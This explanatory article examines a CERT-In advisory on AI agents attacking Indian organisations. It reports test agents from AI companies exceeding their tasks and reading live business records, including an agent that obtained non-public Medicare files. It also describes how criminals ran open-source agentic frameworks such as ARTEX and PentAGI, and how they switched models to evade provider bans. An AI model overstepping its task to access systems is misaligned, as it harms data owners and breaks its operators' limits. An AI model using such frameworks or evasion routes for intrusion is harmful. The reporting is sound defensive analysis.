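# Criminal use of agentic AI tools against Indian systems: CERT-In's October 2026 advisory

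## CERT-In and its October 15 advisory

On October 15, 2026, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), India's national agency for responding to cyberattacks, reported that criminals had used open-source AI tools to break into Indian organisations for money. The tools cut the time between entering a victim's systems and doing the final damage from days to a few hours. Victims who did not fully clean up their systems suffered a second, larger attack within days. The report, published in CERT-In's public series of security warnings, *Advisories*, also covered AI agents that had strayed into Indian systems while AI companies were testing them.

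### The agency and its powers

CERT-In is an agency under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. It has operated since 2004, according to the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation. Its legal mandate came later, when section 70B was added to the Information Technology Act of 2000. The text, in Indian Kanoon's *Section 70B in The Information Technology Act, 2000*, requires the central government to appoint an agency of this name, headed by a Director-General, as the national agency for incident response. The government did so in October 2009.

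Under subsection (4), CERT-In collects, analyses and shares information on cyber incidents, forecasts attacks and warns of them, takes emergency measures, and coordinates the response. It also issues guidelines, advisories and notes on particular software flaws.

CERT-In handled more than 2.94 million incidents in 2025 and issued 1,530 alerts, 390 vulnerability notes and 65 advisories, according to *CERT-In* (2026), a background note from the Press Information Bureau, the Indian government's press office. Advisories are therefore routine, at more than one a week. CERT-In also does forensic work to support police investigations and oversees response teams for particular industries, including CSIRT-Fin, which serves banks, insurers and other financial firms.

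Unlike an advisory, a direction from CERT-In is binding. Subsection (6) lets CERT-In demand information from service providers, data centres, companies and "any other person" and give them directions. Disobeying is an offence under subsection (7). The best-known use of this power is the Directions CERT-In issued in April 2022, which require organisations to report listed kinds of incident within six hours of noticing them and to keep the logs of their computer systems for 180 days.

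A company does not break the law merely by ignoring the October advisory. If criminals then break into its systems, it must still report the incident within six hours, because that duty comes from the 2022 Directions.

*Frontier AI Risk Defence* (2026), a client note by the large Indian law firm Khaitan & Co on an earlier CERT-In advisory about AI, suggests that advisories are closer to orders in practice than the statute implies. The firm concedes that the earlier advisory lacked the statutory force of the 2022 Directions. But it argues that regulators increasingly treat high-severity advisories as a benchmark, and that CERT-In has asked organisations under scrutiny to show that they followed the relevant ones. It also points to draft rules under which online intermediaries would be expected to comply with advisories. Law firms sell compliance work, so they have some reason to see advisories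 as increasingly binding. Still, a company that ignores a published warning and then suffers a breach will probably find it harder to justify its conduct.

### Number, title and rating

The October advisory, CIAD-2026-0049, is the forty-ninth of the year by the agency's numbering. Its main title is *AI Agents as Attack Vectors*, an attack vector being a route by which an attacker gets in. The first half of the subtitle is about agents that got into systems without permission while under evaluation, and the second is about "Misuse of Open-Source Agentic AI Tools Targeting Indian ICT Assets". ICT stands for information and communication technology, and "Indian ICT Assets" covers more or less any computer system in the country.

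CERT-In rated the advisory "critical", the highest of its four severity grades (low, medium, high and critical). For a software flaw, critical means a score of 9.0 to 10.0 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, an industry scale that weighs how easily an attacker can use the flaw and how much harm follows. This advisory concerns a pattern of attacks, with no single flaw to score, so the rating is best read as a judgement of urgency. It does not measure how many organisations the attackers reached or how much they took, and CERT-In's account of the criminal campaign gives neither figure.

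### What the terms mean

CERT-In defines an AI agent as software that can plan its own work, give commands, use tools and act on the internet, and can keep this up "over extended periods". These abilities distinguish an agent from a chatbot. If someone asks a chatbot how a network is laid out, it replies with text and the person has to do the rest. An agent given the same question can choose a scanning program, run it, read the results and decide on the next step, and it can continue for hours. A person still sets the goal but no longer has to sit at the keyboard and make each decision.

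The definition covers agents run by very different people. "Test agent" here means an agent that an AI developer or evaluator runs for research or evaluation. In the criminal cases, the agents were run by attackers who meant to break in.

Much of the advisory concerns credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that prove to a system that their holder may enter. Like a hotel key card, a credential works for anyone who holds it. A program that reads a customer database needs a credential too, and programmers often write it into a settings file or the code itself. If that file ends up on a public website, any visitor can copy the credential. An intruder who uses it looks much like the rightful user, which makes the intrusion harder to notice.

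An API (application programming interface) lets one program give instructions to another. When someone pays for tea by scanning a shopkeeper's code with a phone, the payment app sends a bank the payment request through a chain of API calls, and no clerk reads it. India relies unusually heavily on such exchanges. Its national system for instant payments, the Unified Payments Interface, handled over 21 billion transactions in December 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau. Most important APIs require a credential from the program that calls them, so a thief who has the credential can give the same instructions as that program.

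Penetration testing is breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. It is an established trade in India, and CERT-In promotes it. The agency has approved 231 organisations to carry out security audits, under a framework that includes penetration tests. Most of the audits in 2025 were in banking and finance, power and energy, and transport.

Penetration testers use almost the same methods as criminal hackers but have permission, so software written for testers can also serve criminals. In October CERT-In called the criminals' tools "AI-native offensive-security frameworks", where "offensive security" is the industry's term for testing defences by attacking them. In November it settled on "agentic offensive framework", or AOF, for ready-made software that directs one or more AI agents to probe and break into computer systems.

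### How the advisory is laid out

The advisory opens with a short description that defines an agent and explains how the incidents came to light. CERT-In says it learned of them through voluntary disclosures by AI model providers, its own forensic analysis of suspicious activity, and its own threat hunting (searching for signs of intrusion before anyone has reported one). It adds that the affected organisations could not detect the unauthorised access on their own.

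The advisory then lists four numbered items under three headings. The first two headings name how CERT-In learned of the incidents rather than the kind of incident, which is odd for a security notice.

The first item, under "Voluntary Disclosures", covers test agents that went beyond their tasks and read business records on live Indian systems. The AI companies found these cases in internal reviews and reported them. This item made headlines. The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026), a Reuters report, describes it as the country's first official account of its kind and introduces the criminals near the end as "a second set of cases".

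"CERT-In's Threat Hunting" briefly covers the second item, the criminal one. CERT-In says it observed a financially motivated campaign against Indian entities in which the attackers abused publicly available frameworks, and that people keep misusing and rebranding these frameworks. It also reports seeing a large number of copies running on infrastructure in several countries. These findings come from the agency's own analysts, so it is closer to the evidence here than it was with the Test agents, where it depended on what the companies chose to tell it. No company has come forward with its own account of the criminal cases, however, so outsiders have none to compare with CERT-In's.

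The third heading, "Observations based on analysis by CERT-In", covers both kinds of incident, and item three, on speed, mixes them. Nearly all of that item describes the criminal campaign, in which timelines shrank from days to hours, several agents worked in parallel, and attacks were repeated. The item's last sentence is about the Test agents, which found and used the same exposed credential in separate operations.

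Item four concerns the weaknesses exploited in every recent incident in which an AI agent was the attacker. CERT-In calls them "conventional". In a sentence quoted by The Hindu, it says that AI found and exploited them faster and at greater scale than human attackers. Bot Mutiny, a news site about AI incidents, repeats that sentence in *CERT-In Says AI Agents Read Personal Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (2026), as part of its account of how the Test agents got in, but CERT-In's wording, "in the incidents observed", also covers the criminals' attacks.

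The advisory ends with two sets of measures, according to *AI Agents Have Accessed Indian Firms’ Systems & Sensitive Data Without Permission*, Kanchwala's report for the Free Press Journal. In the first, CERT-In asks AI developers and research teams to keep their tests away from live systems and to tell affected organisations promptly when something goes wrong. The second is for businesses and is mostly about finding and replacing exposed credentials. Only the second can do much about criminals, because they will not follow guidance on responsible testing.

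### From the April warning to the October report

On April 26, 2026, CERT-In issued an earlier advisory on AI and hacking, CIAD-2026-0020, *Defending Against Frontier AI Driven Cyber Risks*. CERT-In rated it "high", one step below the October advisory. "Frontier AI" means the most capable models available at the time, and Zee Business' *CERT-In flags 'high-severity' AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 as the examples.

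According to the April text, such models could search large bodies of source code for flaws, including "zero-day" flaws, which the software's makers do not yet know about. They could write code to exploit a flaw, gather credentials automatically and write convincing fraudulent messages in many languages. They could also carry out multi-stage attacks with minimal human input, according to Outlook Business' *AI Cyber Risks Surge*, and combine several exploits to get into a company's network. CERT-In expected this to make attacks cheaper and reduce the skill criminals need. It urged organisations to fix critical flaws within 24 hours, require a second proof of identity at login and treat every request for access as untrustworthy until checked.

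*India's CERT-In Issues High-Severity Warning on AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, notes that the warning reported no specific incidents. The government still took it seriously. In the same month as the warning, the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, called in the heads of the banking sector to discuss the risk with the central bank and CERT-In. In May, CERT-In (2026) followed up with a 38-page blueprint of defences.

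By October, CERT-In's wording had changed from "can" to "has observed", and it reported that attackers had used agents against Indian targets and described how the attacks ran. The advisory therefore drew on actual intrusions, whereas a warning about capability relies on tests of models and on reasoning about what criminals would do with them. Such a warning can overstate or understate the threat, since criminals may not bother with a new tool or may already be using it unnoticed.

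The incidents only partly confirmed the April warning. CERT-In was right about speed, but its two statements measure different intervals. In April it warned that attackers could exploit a flaw within hours of its discovery. In October it described a few hours between initial access, when an attacker first gets into a victim's systems, and the final damage. Quick patching helps with the first interval but does little about the second, which begins when the attacker is already inside.

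The October advisory traces the damage to ordinary lapses, whereas the April one focused on the ability of frontier models to discover unknown flaws. *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that the list of weaknesses begins with credentials and keys left in source code and configuration files. The April advisory addressed some of these lapses by telling organisations to remove default credentials and services they no longer used. But an organisation that took from it mainly the need to patch new flaws within a day would have prepared for a cleverer attack than the ones CERT-In later found.

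CERT-In issued more advisories on the subject in November. In one, it gave the name CRAFTY FALCON to an AI-assisted attacker of Indian financial firms.

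## Test agents and criminal users: how the advisory tells them apart

CERT-In sorts the incidents into two categories, mainly by who ran the agent and why. In both, the software fits CERT-In's definition of an AI agent and got in through ordinary security lapses.

| | Test agents | Criminal users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who ran the agents | AI companies, for research and evaluation | Attackers whom CERT-In did not identify in October |
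| Who chose the target | Apparently no person; the agents reached Indian systems by exceeding their tasks | The attackers, who aimed at Indian organisations |
| Whether anyone meant harm | CERT-In reports no such intent | Yes, for financial gain |
| Tools | The AI companies' own models | Publicly available frameworks built for security testing |
| What the agents did | Read business records, including personal data and confidential material | Scouted systems, broke in and reached the final damage within hours |
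| How the incidents came to light | Internal reviews by the AI companies, which then told CERT-In | CERT-In's threat hunting, probably helped by forensic analysis |
| Victims named | None | None |

### What the Test agents did

CERT-In says it received "multiple voluntary disclosures" from AI model providers. While working on the internet for research and evaluation, some of the providers' models had reached the live systems of Indian organisations, meaning systems in daily use rather than practice copies. CERT-In does not say how many disclosures it received or how many organisations were involved, and it does not name the providers.

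The agents got in with credentials and connection settings that the organisations had left exposed. Some were in application configurations and some in public code repositories, where programmers store and share code. Others came from "permissive cloud service roles". A cloud role is a set of permissions that a cloud customer gives a program, and a permissive one allows more than the program needs. An agent that obtains such a role can open a database that nobody meant it to see, without bypassing any security controls.

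CERT-In says the models' actions "exceeded the authorization of their assigned tasks". Here, "authorization" refers to the AI companies' instructions to the agents, but the Indian organisations had given no permission. An agent could follow its developer's instructions exactly and still access someone's server without permission. CERT-In covers this case by also calling the access unauthorised.

CERT-In reports that Test agents read data, but does not report that they changed or deleted records, took money or stopped a system from working. When an agent reads a customer file, the contents enter its working record, which the developer normally keeps to study the test. Some Indian personal data may therefore have ended up on the AI companies' computers. CERT-In's account of the incidents does not cover what the companies did with it.

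A case in Australia suggests how an agent with a harmless task can end up in this position. *When AI agents go rogue* (Seth, 2026), an opinion article in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer two days before the advisory, describes how an OpenAI agent got into a portal for Australian Medicare statistics on June 18. Its reported task was to find public information about spending on medicines. When it did not find this on the portal, it obtained non-public files. Seth concludes that an AI system need not turn "evil" to be dangerous, because it may pursue an ordinary goal in a way its makers did not expect.

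In September, CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence think tank, drew a similar lesson from an incident involving Anthropic's Claude. It argued that a powerful system in a "poorly bounded environment" can do harm without malice. It advised defence organisations to treat a testing agent with internet access as a "high-risk insider capability", and to use technical controls to separate simulations from real networks rather than rely on instructions in the prompt.

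The Straits Times mentions several such cases in its report on the advisory: OpenAI models that breached a start-up during testing, at least four instances in 2026 of Anthropic models hacking external systems, and the Australian website. These are background, and none of them shows whose agents reached India or which companies made the disclosures to CERT-In.

### What puts a case in the criminal category

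CERT-In says that in the criminal cases, attackers "deliberately used" open-source agentic tools for reconnaissance (mapping a target's systems before an attack), for exploiting weaknesses, and for intrusions meant to make money. The word "deliberately" is mainly what distinguishes these cases from those involving test agents. An agent that finds an exposed password and uses it is doing what a criminal user intends, but it is departing from the task a tester gave it.

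The choice of target is a less reliable test than it appears in the table. CERT-In describes a campaign against Indian entities, so somebody presumably decided to attack India, but it does not say whether a person or an agent picked each victim. A criminal can tell an agent to search a wide range of addresses and attack the weakest, without choosing any particular company. The criminal is still responsible, having sent the agent to find someone to rob. The distinction depends on why people started the agent, and the test agents' developers had a different purpose.

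The tools do not cleanly separate the categories either. The criminals used ready-made frameworks and the AI companies used their own models, but such frameworks need an AI model to work. CERT-In's October description of the campaign does not name the models, so the two kinds of agent could have been running on models from the same company, with different people giving the instructions.

CERT-In also learned the purpose of the two kinds of intrusion in different ways. An AI company knows what task it gave its agent and usually has a log of each step, so it can show that the task had nothing to do with the Indian organisation. But it also has an obvious interest in describing an intrusion as a test that went wrong, and CERT-In does not say whether it examined the companies' logs itself. Nobody volunteered an explanation for the criminal intrusions, so CERT-In's analysts must have inferred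 the financial motive from what the attackers did. That inference is reasonable if the attackers went after money, though it is less direct than seeing their instructions.

### How each kind came to light

CERT-In says that in every Test-agent case, the affected organisation learned of the intrusion only because the AI company found it in an internal review and admitted it.

CERT-In found the criminal campaign through its own threat hunting. The advisory's introduction also lists forensic analysis of suspicious activity as a source, but doesn't tie it to either category. This analysis starts from a trace that already looks suspicious and reconstructs what happened. It probably concerned the criminal cases, since CERT-In attributes all the Test-agent cases to disclosure by the companies.

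CERT-In states generally that the affected organisations could not detect the access themselves. That is harder to apply to the criminal cases, because some of those victims tried to clean up their systems. They must have found out at some point, perhaps from CERT-In or from the damage. Most likely, they missed the entry and learned of it too late.

Both routes of discovery can miss incidents, because AI companies voluntarily disclose only what they notice and decide to report, and threat hunters find only what they know how to look for. CERT-In could also misclassify an incident. If a developer never noticed that its agent had strayed, or noticed but didn't report it, CERT-In's analysts might find traces of what looks like an unknown intruder using a stolen credential, with nothing to identify it as a test.

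The advisory does not show whether test agents or criminal users are the larger problem. CERT-In reports "multiple" disclosures and describes one campaign, but these counts cannot be compared because one campaign can have many victims and several disclosures can concern the same organisation.

### How the press presented the split

Most Indian and foreign news reports led with the Test agents, as CERT-In had. The agents were the newer story, because CERT-In had been warning about criminal misuse of AI since April, and The Hacker News (2026), a cybersecurity news site, had repeated that warning in May.

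Among the early news stories, the Press Trust of India (PTI) gave the fullest account of both categories. The first sentence of the version in The New Indian Express mentions both the agents that read confidential data and the "threat actors" using open-source tools. PTI then describes "two distinct categories", starting with the test agents, and introduces the criminals as "a separate trend" that CERT-In had found by its own threat hunting.

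The newspapers' headlines did not reflect that balance. The New Indian Express ran a PTI story under the headline "AI agents access confidential data". Deccan Chronicle ran the same story as *Autonomous AI Agents Access Live Systems of Indian Orgs* (2026), with a line below the headline about AI companies disclosing the incidents after internal reviews. Someone who read only the top of either page would not have learned that criminals were involved. Kanchwala's headline and summary for the Free Press Journal also cover only the test agents, and the Reuters story, in the version in The Straits Times, mentions the criminals only in the last two of its eight paragraphs.

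Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026) covered test agents and criminal users in a single paragraph, well down the page. It also softened one finding, reporting that "most" of the targeted companies did not know of the breach, whereas CERT-In said that none of the organisations in the disclosed cases had detected it.

The newspaper's story relies on comments from industry executives, most of them from companies that sell security products. Some of their advice fits neither test agents nor criminal users. Sunil Sharma of the security firm Sophos recommended treating each AI agent as a distinct identity with as few permissions as possible, and Atul Arya of Blackstraw, a technology services company, wanted a human to approve anything consequential or irreversible. A company can do both with agents it runs itself, but the agents in the advisory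 belonged to AI developers and criminals, and the Indian organisations had no say in how either group supervised them. Sharma also suggested keeping tests separate from live systems, which does apply to the AI developers.

Hindustan Times came closest to giving the two categories equal weight. The headline of its explainer, *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (2026), leads with the distinction. In the summary line, the newspaper mentions the agents that strayed from safety tests, then those that criminals ran, and adds that both exploited well-known security gaps.

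*What AI Agent Attacks Mean for India's Cyberspace* (Goswamy, 2026), an analysis published a month later for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives the criminals even less attention. Its summary introduces the subject as India's first disclosed cyber incident "carried out by an AI agent rather than a human". That description fits the Test agents reasonably well but fits the criminal campaign badly, because there people chose to attack and used agents to do the work. The summary also presents the affair as a test of whether India and the United States can manage the risks of frontier AI together. That makes sense for incidents at AI companies that governments can talk to, but less sense for criminals using free software that anyone can download.

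News reports reasonably led with the test agents, since an official admission of this kind was new. That emphasis was less useful to an Indian company deciding what to fix. Someone reading the headlines could easily conclude that only a few AI developers needed to act and that better-run tests would remove the danger.

### What intent changes for a victim

Suppose an Indian lender leaves the password to its customer database in a public code repository, and a test agent and a criminal's agent each find it and read the same ten thousand customer files. The lender's records of the two incidents would look much the same, each showing a valid password, a successful login and a series of requests for data. Rajesh Chhabra of the security company Acronis made a related point to Business Standard, that security measures may raise no alarm when an intruder has a working credential.

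The customers have lost their privacy either way, but intent affects what happens to them next. A criminal may sell the files, use them for fraud or demand money for not publishing them. An AI company has little reason to do any of that, and a customer or regulator can ask it to delete its copies. The test agent is therefore likely to cause much less harm, provided that the company tells the truth and secures the data it has collected.

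The lender can also treat Monday's intrusion as a warning about Tuesday's. If a Test agent could find an exposed password during an unrelated task, a criminal's agent could find it by looking for it. CERT-In reports that Test agents worked out and used the same exposed credential again in separate operations, so at least one exposed credential kept working long enough to be used twice. A company that hears from an AI developer about such an intrusion therefore still has reason to worry, even though nobody meant any harm.

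Victims do not know the intruder's intent in the first hours, so they cannot base their response on it. The disclosed incidents could be recognised as tests only after the AI companies came forward. Until then, a company that spots an unexplained login has to assume the intruder is a criminal, especially as the criminals needed only a few hours to get from entry to final damage. It has to shut the intruder out, replace the credential and find out what else that credential gave access to. CERT-In's 2022 Directions also require organisations to report unauthorised access to systems or data, whatever the intruder's motive, within six hours of noticing the incident or being told about it. A message from an AI company can therefore start the six-hour period.

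How a victim should respond depends on who was behind the intrusion. If it was an AI company's test agent, the company can stop the agent, hand over a log of every file it opened and confirm what has been deleted. If it was criminals, the victim has to involve the police, reconstruct the intrusion from its own records, which may be incomplete, and prepare for the criminals to return.

### Intent in Indian law

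Intent has its clearest effect in sections 43 and 66 of the Information Technology Act of 2000. Section 43 bars a person from doing certain things to a computer, such as accessing it or copying its data, without permission from its owner or the person in charge of it. Anyone who does so is liable to compensate the person affected, who does not have to prove a dishonest motive.

Section 66 makes the same acts a crime if the person does them "dishonestly" or "fraudulently". India's general criminal law defines both words. A person acts dishonestly if they intend a wrongful gain for one person or a wrongful loss for another, and fraudulently if they intend to defraud. The maximum penalty is three years in prison, a fine of 500,000 rupees, or both.

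The first question is therefore whether the user had permission, and the second is what the user intended. A penetration tester hired by a bank to attack its systems has permission, so section 43 does not apply. If the same tester uses the same software to attack a second bank without permission, out of curiosity, that bank can claim compensation. If the tester's aim is to steal, the attack is also a crime under section 66.

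The criminal campaign clearly fits section 66, because the attackers had no permission and were after money, which shows they intended wrongful gain. Section 66C, which punishes the dishonest or fraudulent use of another person's password, may also apply. Section 75 extends the Act to offences committed from abroad against a computer in India, so the Act can apply even when the tools run in several countries. The police still have to find the attackers and get another government to hand them over.

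Sections 43 and 66 of the Act apply to a "person", which in Indian law includes a company but not a piece of software, so any claim over the test agents would have to be against their developer. An Indian organisation could argue that the developer started the agent, connected it to the internet and is answerable for where it went. Section 11 offers some support by analogy, since it attributes an electronic message to its originator even when a system the originator programmed sends it automatically. The developer could reply that section 11 is about messages, and that it never "accessed" the Indian system in the sense of section 43 because it had given its agent a different task. It could hardly argue that it had permission, since carelessly leaving a password in public does not authorise others to use it.

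The wording of section 43 seems to favour the argument for compensation, because liability depends on whether the owners gave permission, and they did not.

A prosecution under section 66 would be much harder. Dishonesty requires an intention to cause wrongful gain or loss, and a developer that wanted its agent to do something else had no such intention. After several public incidents, a developer that again gives an agent internet access without firm limits can foresee what may happen. That would support a negligence claim but would not amount to dishonesty. This could change if the developer found Indian customer records in its logs and chose to exploit them.

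This is a reading of the statute, and a court might take another view. CERT-In cites neither section in its account of the two categories, nor do Reuters and Business Standard in their reports. Indian industry is still working on the wider question of who bears the consequences when agents act independently. Two weeks after the advisory, the Data Security Council of India, an industry body, published a discussion paper on that question. According to Rediff's *DSCI Releases India-Focused AI Liability Guide For Agentic AI* (2026), the paper explains how existing legal doctrines apply to autonomous systems that combine several vendors' products, and the council has invited comments on it.

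In the October cases, the AI companies identified themselves to CERT-In, while the human criminals did not. In contrast, Governance Now's *Agentic AI* (2026), a report on a cyberlaw conference in late November, opens by suggesting that a hacker "with two hands and two legs" may be easier to find than an AI agent. But CERT-In has not published the companies' names, and an Indian customer whose records a Test agent read would need a name before claiming compensation.

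## The open-source tools the attackers used

In its October 2026 advisory, CERT-In did not name the "publicly available AI-native offensive-security frameworks" that the attackers had abused. Anyone can download such software, usually for free and with its source code. The industry calls a program "AI-native" if it was designed around an AI model from the start, rather than given an AI feature later. A framework is a set of components that users can rearrange and add to.

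CERT-In took the number of copies in use as a sign that "ready-made agentic intrusion capabilities" are now widely available. Criminals no longer have to assemble such a system themselves, because another programmer has done most of that work.

### How a framework works

The frameworks are broadly similar in design. Each one turns an AI model's text into action and brings back the result.

A penetration tester hired to check a hospital's appointment website might give one of these frameworks the site's address and a goal, such as finding out whether an outsider could read patients' files. A planning model breaks the goal into smaller jobs, usually starting with finding out which of the hospital's computers face the internet. ARTEX, the most widely reported of the frameworks, works this way, according to *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), an analysis by Cisco's threat research group, Talos. A planner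 agent sets the tasks and worker agents carry them out.

The workers mostly use programs that human testers have relied on for years, such as scanners that list the software running on a server. A connector starts each program and passes its output back to the model as text. PentAGI, another framework, connects to more than 20 such programs, according to SourcePulse's *pentagi by vxcontrol*, a directory entry for the project. Red Hot Cyber's *Penetration testing tools are evolving* (2026) attributes the rapid spread of open-source agentic tools partly to the maturity of these older programs. Their makers had already solved the hard technical problems, so a framework's developer mainly had to let a model operate the programs.

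A long test produces more results than a model can consider at once, so ARTEX stores them outside the model in a shared graph, which links each computer it has found to its weaknesses and other related findings. A worker starting a new task can look up the other workers' findings. For example, if one worker finds a password in a settings file, another can try it on a database.

PentAGI divides the work among specialised agents. Help Net Security's *PentAGI* describes an "orchestrator" agent that receives the goal and coordinates three others: a researcher that looks up known flaws, a developer that plans the attack and an executor that runs the commands. The executor works inside containers, sealed-off compartments that protect the tester's own machine from mistakes.

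An ordinary vulnerability scanner runs a fixed list of checks and reports the results, and a person decides what to do next. A framework's agents read the report and choose the next step themselves. In a later advisory, issued in November and summarised in The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026), CERT-In reported that the frameworks it had found in use changed their scripts and methods after an error or a blocked attempt. They also wrote exploits for known flaws, partly by analysing the patches that fix them. A patch helps attackers because it shows what the software's maker had to change, and many organisations take weeks to install it.

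ARTEX has no model of its own. It connects to outside ones such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026), a Reuters report. PentAGI also works with models from several companies. A framework can therefore become more capable when its user connects it to a better model, even if its code hasn't changed.

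### Why testers build them and criminals want them

Penetration testing by people is slow and expensive. A company may pay for one test a year, although its programmers change its systems every week. PentAGI's makers want to automate the whole job, which Help Net Security says involves specialised tools, manual coordination and written procedures. A small organisation that can't afford a consultant might then test itself regularly.

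Some of this work began at universities. Gelei Deng and colleagues presented the original PentestGPT in 2024 at USENIX Security, a leading academic conference. The current version can go from scouting a target to exploiting its weaknesses with no person involved, according to Help Net Security's *PentestGPT* (2026). Researchers publish such code so that others can check the results and improve on the method.

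Criminals save the same time and money. A hired tester has a contract listing the systems to be tested, but a framework cannot reliably check that the contract exists. Companies that sell testing software can also ask buyers who they are, while a free download leaves no customer record.

The frameworks also make up for attackers' lack of skill. In November, CERT-In said the attackers' tools could write customised attack scripts and adapt malware to a system's responses with minimal human intervention, according to Prokerala's *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency IANS. The security company Check Point gained a view of attackers' own ARTEX consoles, and its *Inside ARTEX* (2026) reports that attackers could set a goal and leave the agents to pursue it, often with very little human involvement.

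### The four tools CERT-In named

On November 4, in advisory CIAD-2026-0058, CERT-In listed ARTEX, PentAGI, Cairn and CyberStrikeAI as tools used by CRAFTY FALCON, its name for the attacker of Indian financial firms. It did not say which incidents it attributed to CRAFTY FALCON, so nobody outside the investigation can match a tool to a victim. The attackers also may not have used all four tools in the intrusions behind the October advisory.

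A developer who uses the name Autumn-27 created ARTEX and published it on the code-hosting site GitHub in July 2026, with the stated aim of helping organisations test and improve their security. Cisco Talos says that within weeks both criminals and groups conducting targeted intrusions were using it. On October 8, after investigators had linked the tool to intrusions at South Korean banks, Autumn-27 announced that ARTEX would become closed source, with no more public versions or support. The developer opposed illegal use and disclaimed responsibility for it.

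PentAGI comes from a project called VXControl, which describes it as a system for automating penetration tests. The operator can watch the agents at work through a web page.

Less is known about Cairn. InternetUA's *Хакери атакували індійські фінансові установи за допомогою китайського ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes it as an open platform for running several agents together. According to the report, an attacker combined Cairn with DeepSeek and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and broke into the websites of more than 100 companies in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The operation cost about $5,000, or less than $50 per company. At that cost, an attacker can make a profit even if most victims have little worth stealing.

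The Hacker News classifies CyberStrikeAI, like the other three, as an offensive penetration testing tool. In its report on the November advisory, Reuters does not name the maker of CyberStrikeAI or Cairn.

Other frameworks are also available. Cisco Talos mentions HexStrike AI, which connects to several existing AI programs, and Hephaestus, which an operator can control entirely through the messaging app Telegram. LeMagIT's *Test d'intrusion* (2026), a French report on the misuse of such frameworks, stresses that ARTEX is far from the only one. An organisation that blocked only the four tools on CERT-In's list would therefore still be exposed to similar software.

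### Copies under new names

CERT-In says people keep "rebranding" frameworks, which means copying the code, giving it a new name and perhaps a new look, and passing it on. This is often legal. PentAGI's MIT licence, for example, lets anyone copy, change and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice. A security company might rebrand a framework to offer it to clients under its own logo. For a criminal, a new name can defeat security products that look for the old one, and it can make a free tool look worth paying for. CERT-In gives no examples, so it is unclear which of these motives it mostly saw.

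It also gives no figure for the "large number" of copies it found running in several countries, but security companies have published counts. Check Point found 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX, 1,608 of which were live and publicly accessible at the time. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*, published on November 9, reports more than 1,400. Cisco Talos found more than 700 reachable copies of PentAGI.

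These are counts of installations, some of which surely belong to honest testers, researchers and curious programmers. TechRadar reports that at least a tenth of the ARTEX copies were used alongside other malicious tools, which suggests criminal use in those cases but is little evidence about the rest.

The counts also miss some copies. Cisco Talos searched for web pages with "PentAGI" in the title, which would not find copies that operators had renamed or kept off the public internet. A careful criminal is more likely than an honest tester to rename or hide a copy, so the counts may miss a larger share of the copies used for crime.

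The spread across countries is weak evidence of where the users are, because someone in one country can rent a server in another within minutes.

### What "Chinese-linked" means

CERT-In named four tools, at least two of which security researchers had linked to China, according to the Reuters story in Business Standard's version, *China-linked tools used in AI-driven cyberattacks on Indian financial firms* (2026). CERT-In did not say who was behind the breaches or where the group operated, and it did not call the attacks state-sponsored. The broadcaster CNA ran the Reuters story under the headline *India flags Chinese-linked AI tools in hacking campaign against financial firms* (2026), which a reader could easily take to mean that India had accused China.

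Reuters names only one of the "at least two" tools, ARTEX, which it calls "China-made" because its developer is Chinese. It does not explain the second tool's connection.

When anyone can download a program, its developer's nationality is weak evidence of who is using it. In November, Kevin Joensen of the Danish company Baldur Security ran ARTEX against the company's own internet domain, using GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Joensen 2026, *ARTEX, go hack yourself*). An analyst who looked only at the software would have seen a Chinese tool and model attacking a Danish business, when the business was testing the tool on itself.

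Attackers also mix products from different countries. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) reports findings from the American security company CrowdStrike about one ARTEX operator. The operator ran ARTEX mainly on a DeepSeek model and also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in Claude Code. DeepSeek and GLM are Chinese, while Grok and Claude Code are American, so the products' origins don't show where the operator is from.

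CrowdStrike came to suspect someone in China in that case based on other evidence. It found personal details linked to the suspect while analysing AI records, according to AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026). CrowdStrike nonetheless titled its report *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026).

The tool's origin is still some evidence of who the attackers were. Cisco Talos says that ARTEX's users are largely financially motivated criminals and attackers with a "China nexus". Reuters, citing CrowdStrike, reports that a China-linked group used it to spy on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. A tool by a Chinese developer probably reached Chinese-speaking users first, but its origin reveals less about its users as it is copied and translated, and by November there were a great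 many copies. No public evidence connects the intruders in India to the Chinese state.

### Where someone could cut off the tools

If a model's provider recognises an attack and closes the attacker's account, the framework's agents stop until the attacker finds another model. The provider may also have records that help investigators. Closing the account is probably the quickest way for an outsider to interrupt an attack, but it has several weaknesses.

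A model's provider has to recognise an attack before it can stop it, and a criminal's requests can look just like those of a hired tester. An attacker who is blocked can also change models. ARTEX works with many, and the operator CrowdStrike studied already had access to several from different makers. That operator probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller, a business that buys access to a model and sells it on. In that case, the provider sees the reseller's account, and closing it would cut off all the reseller's other customers.

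Blocking accounts does not stop an attacker who has a copy of the model. DeepSeek and Zhipu AI have released models as "open weights", so anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained model and run it on their own or rented machines. The developer then has no account to close and no requests to inspect. Running a large model requires expensive hardware, so many criminals will keep paying providers for access. Providers can still catch those criminals, and any who choose a closed model because it is better.

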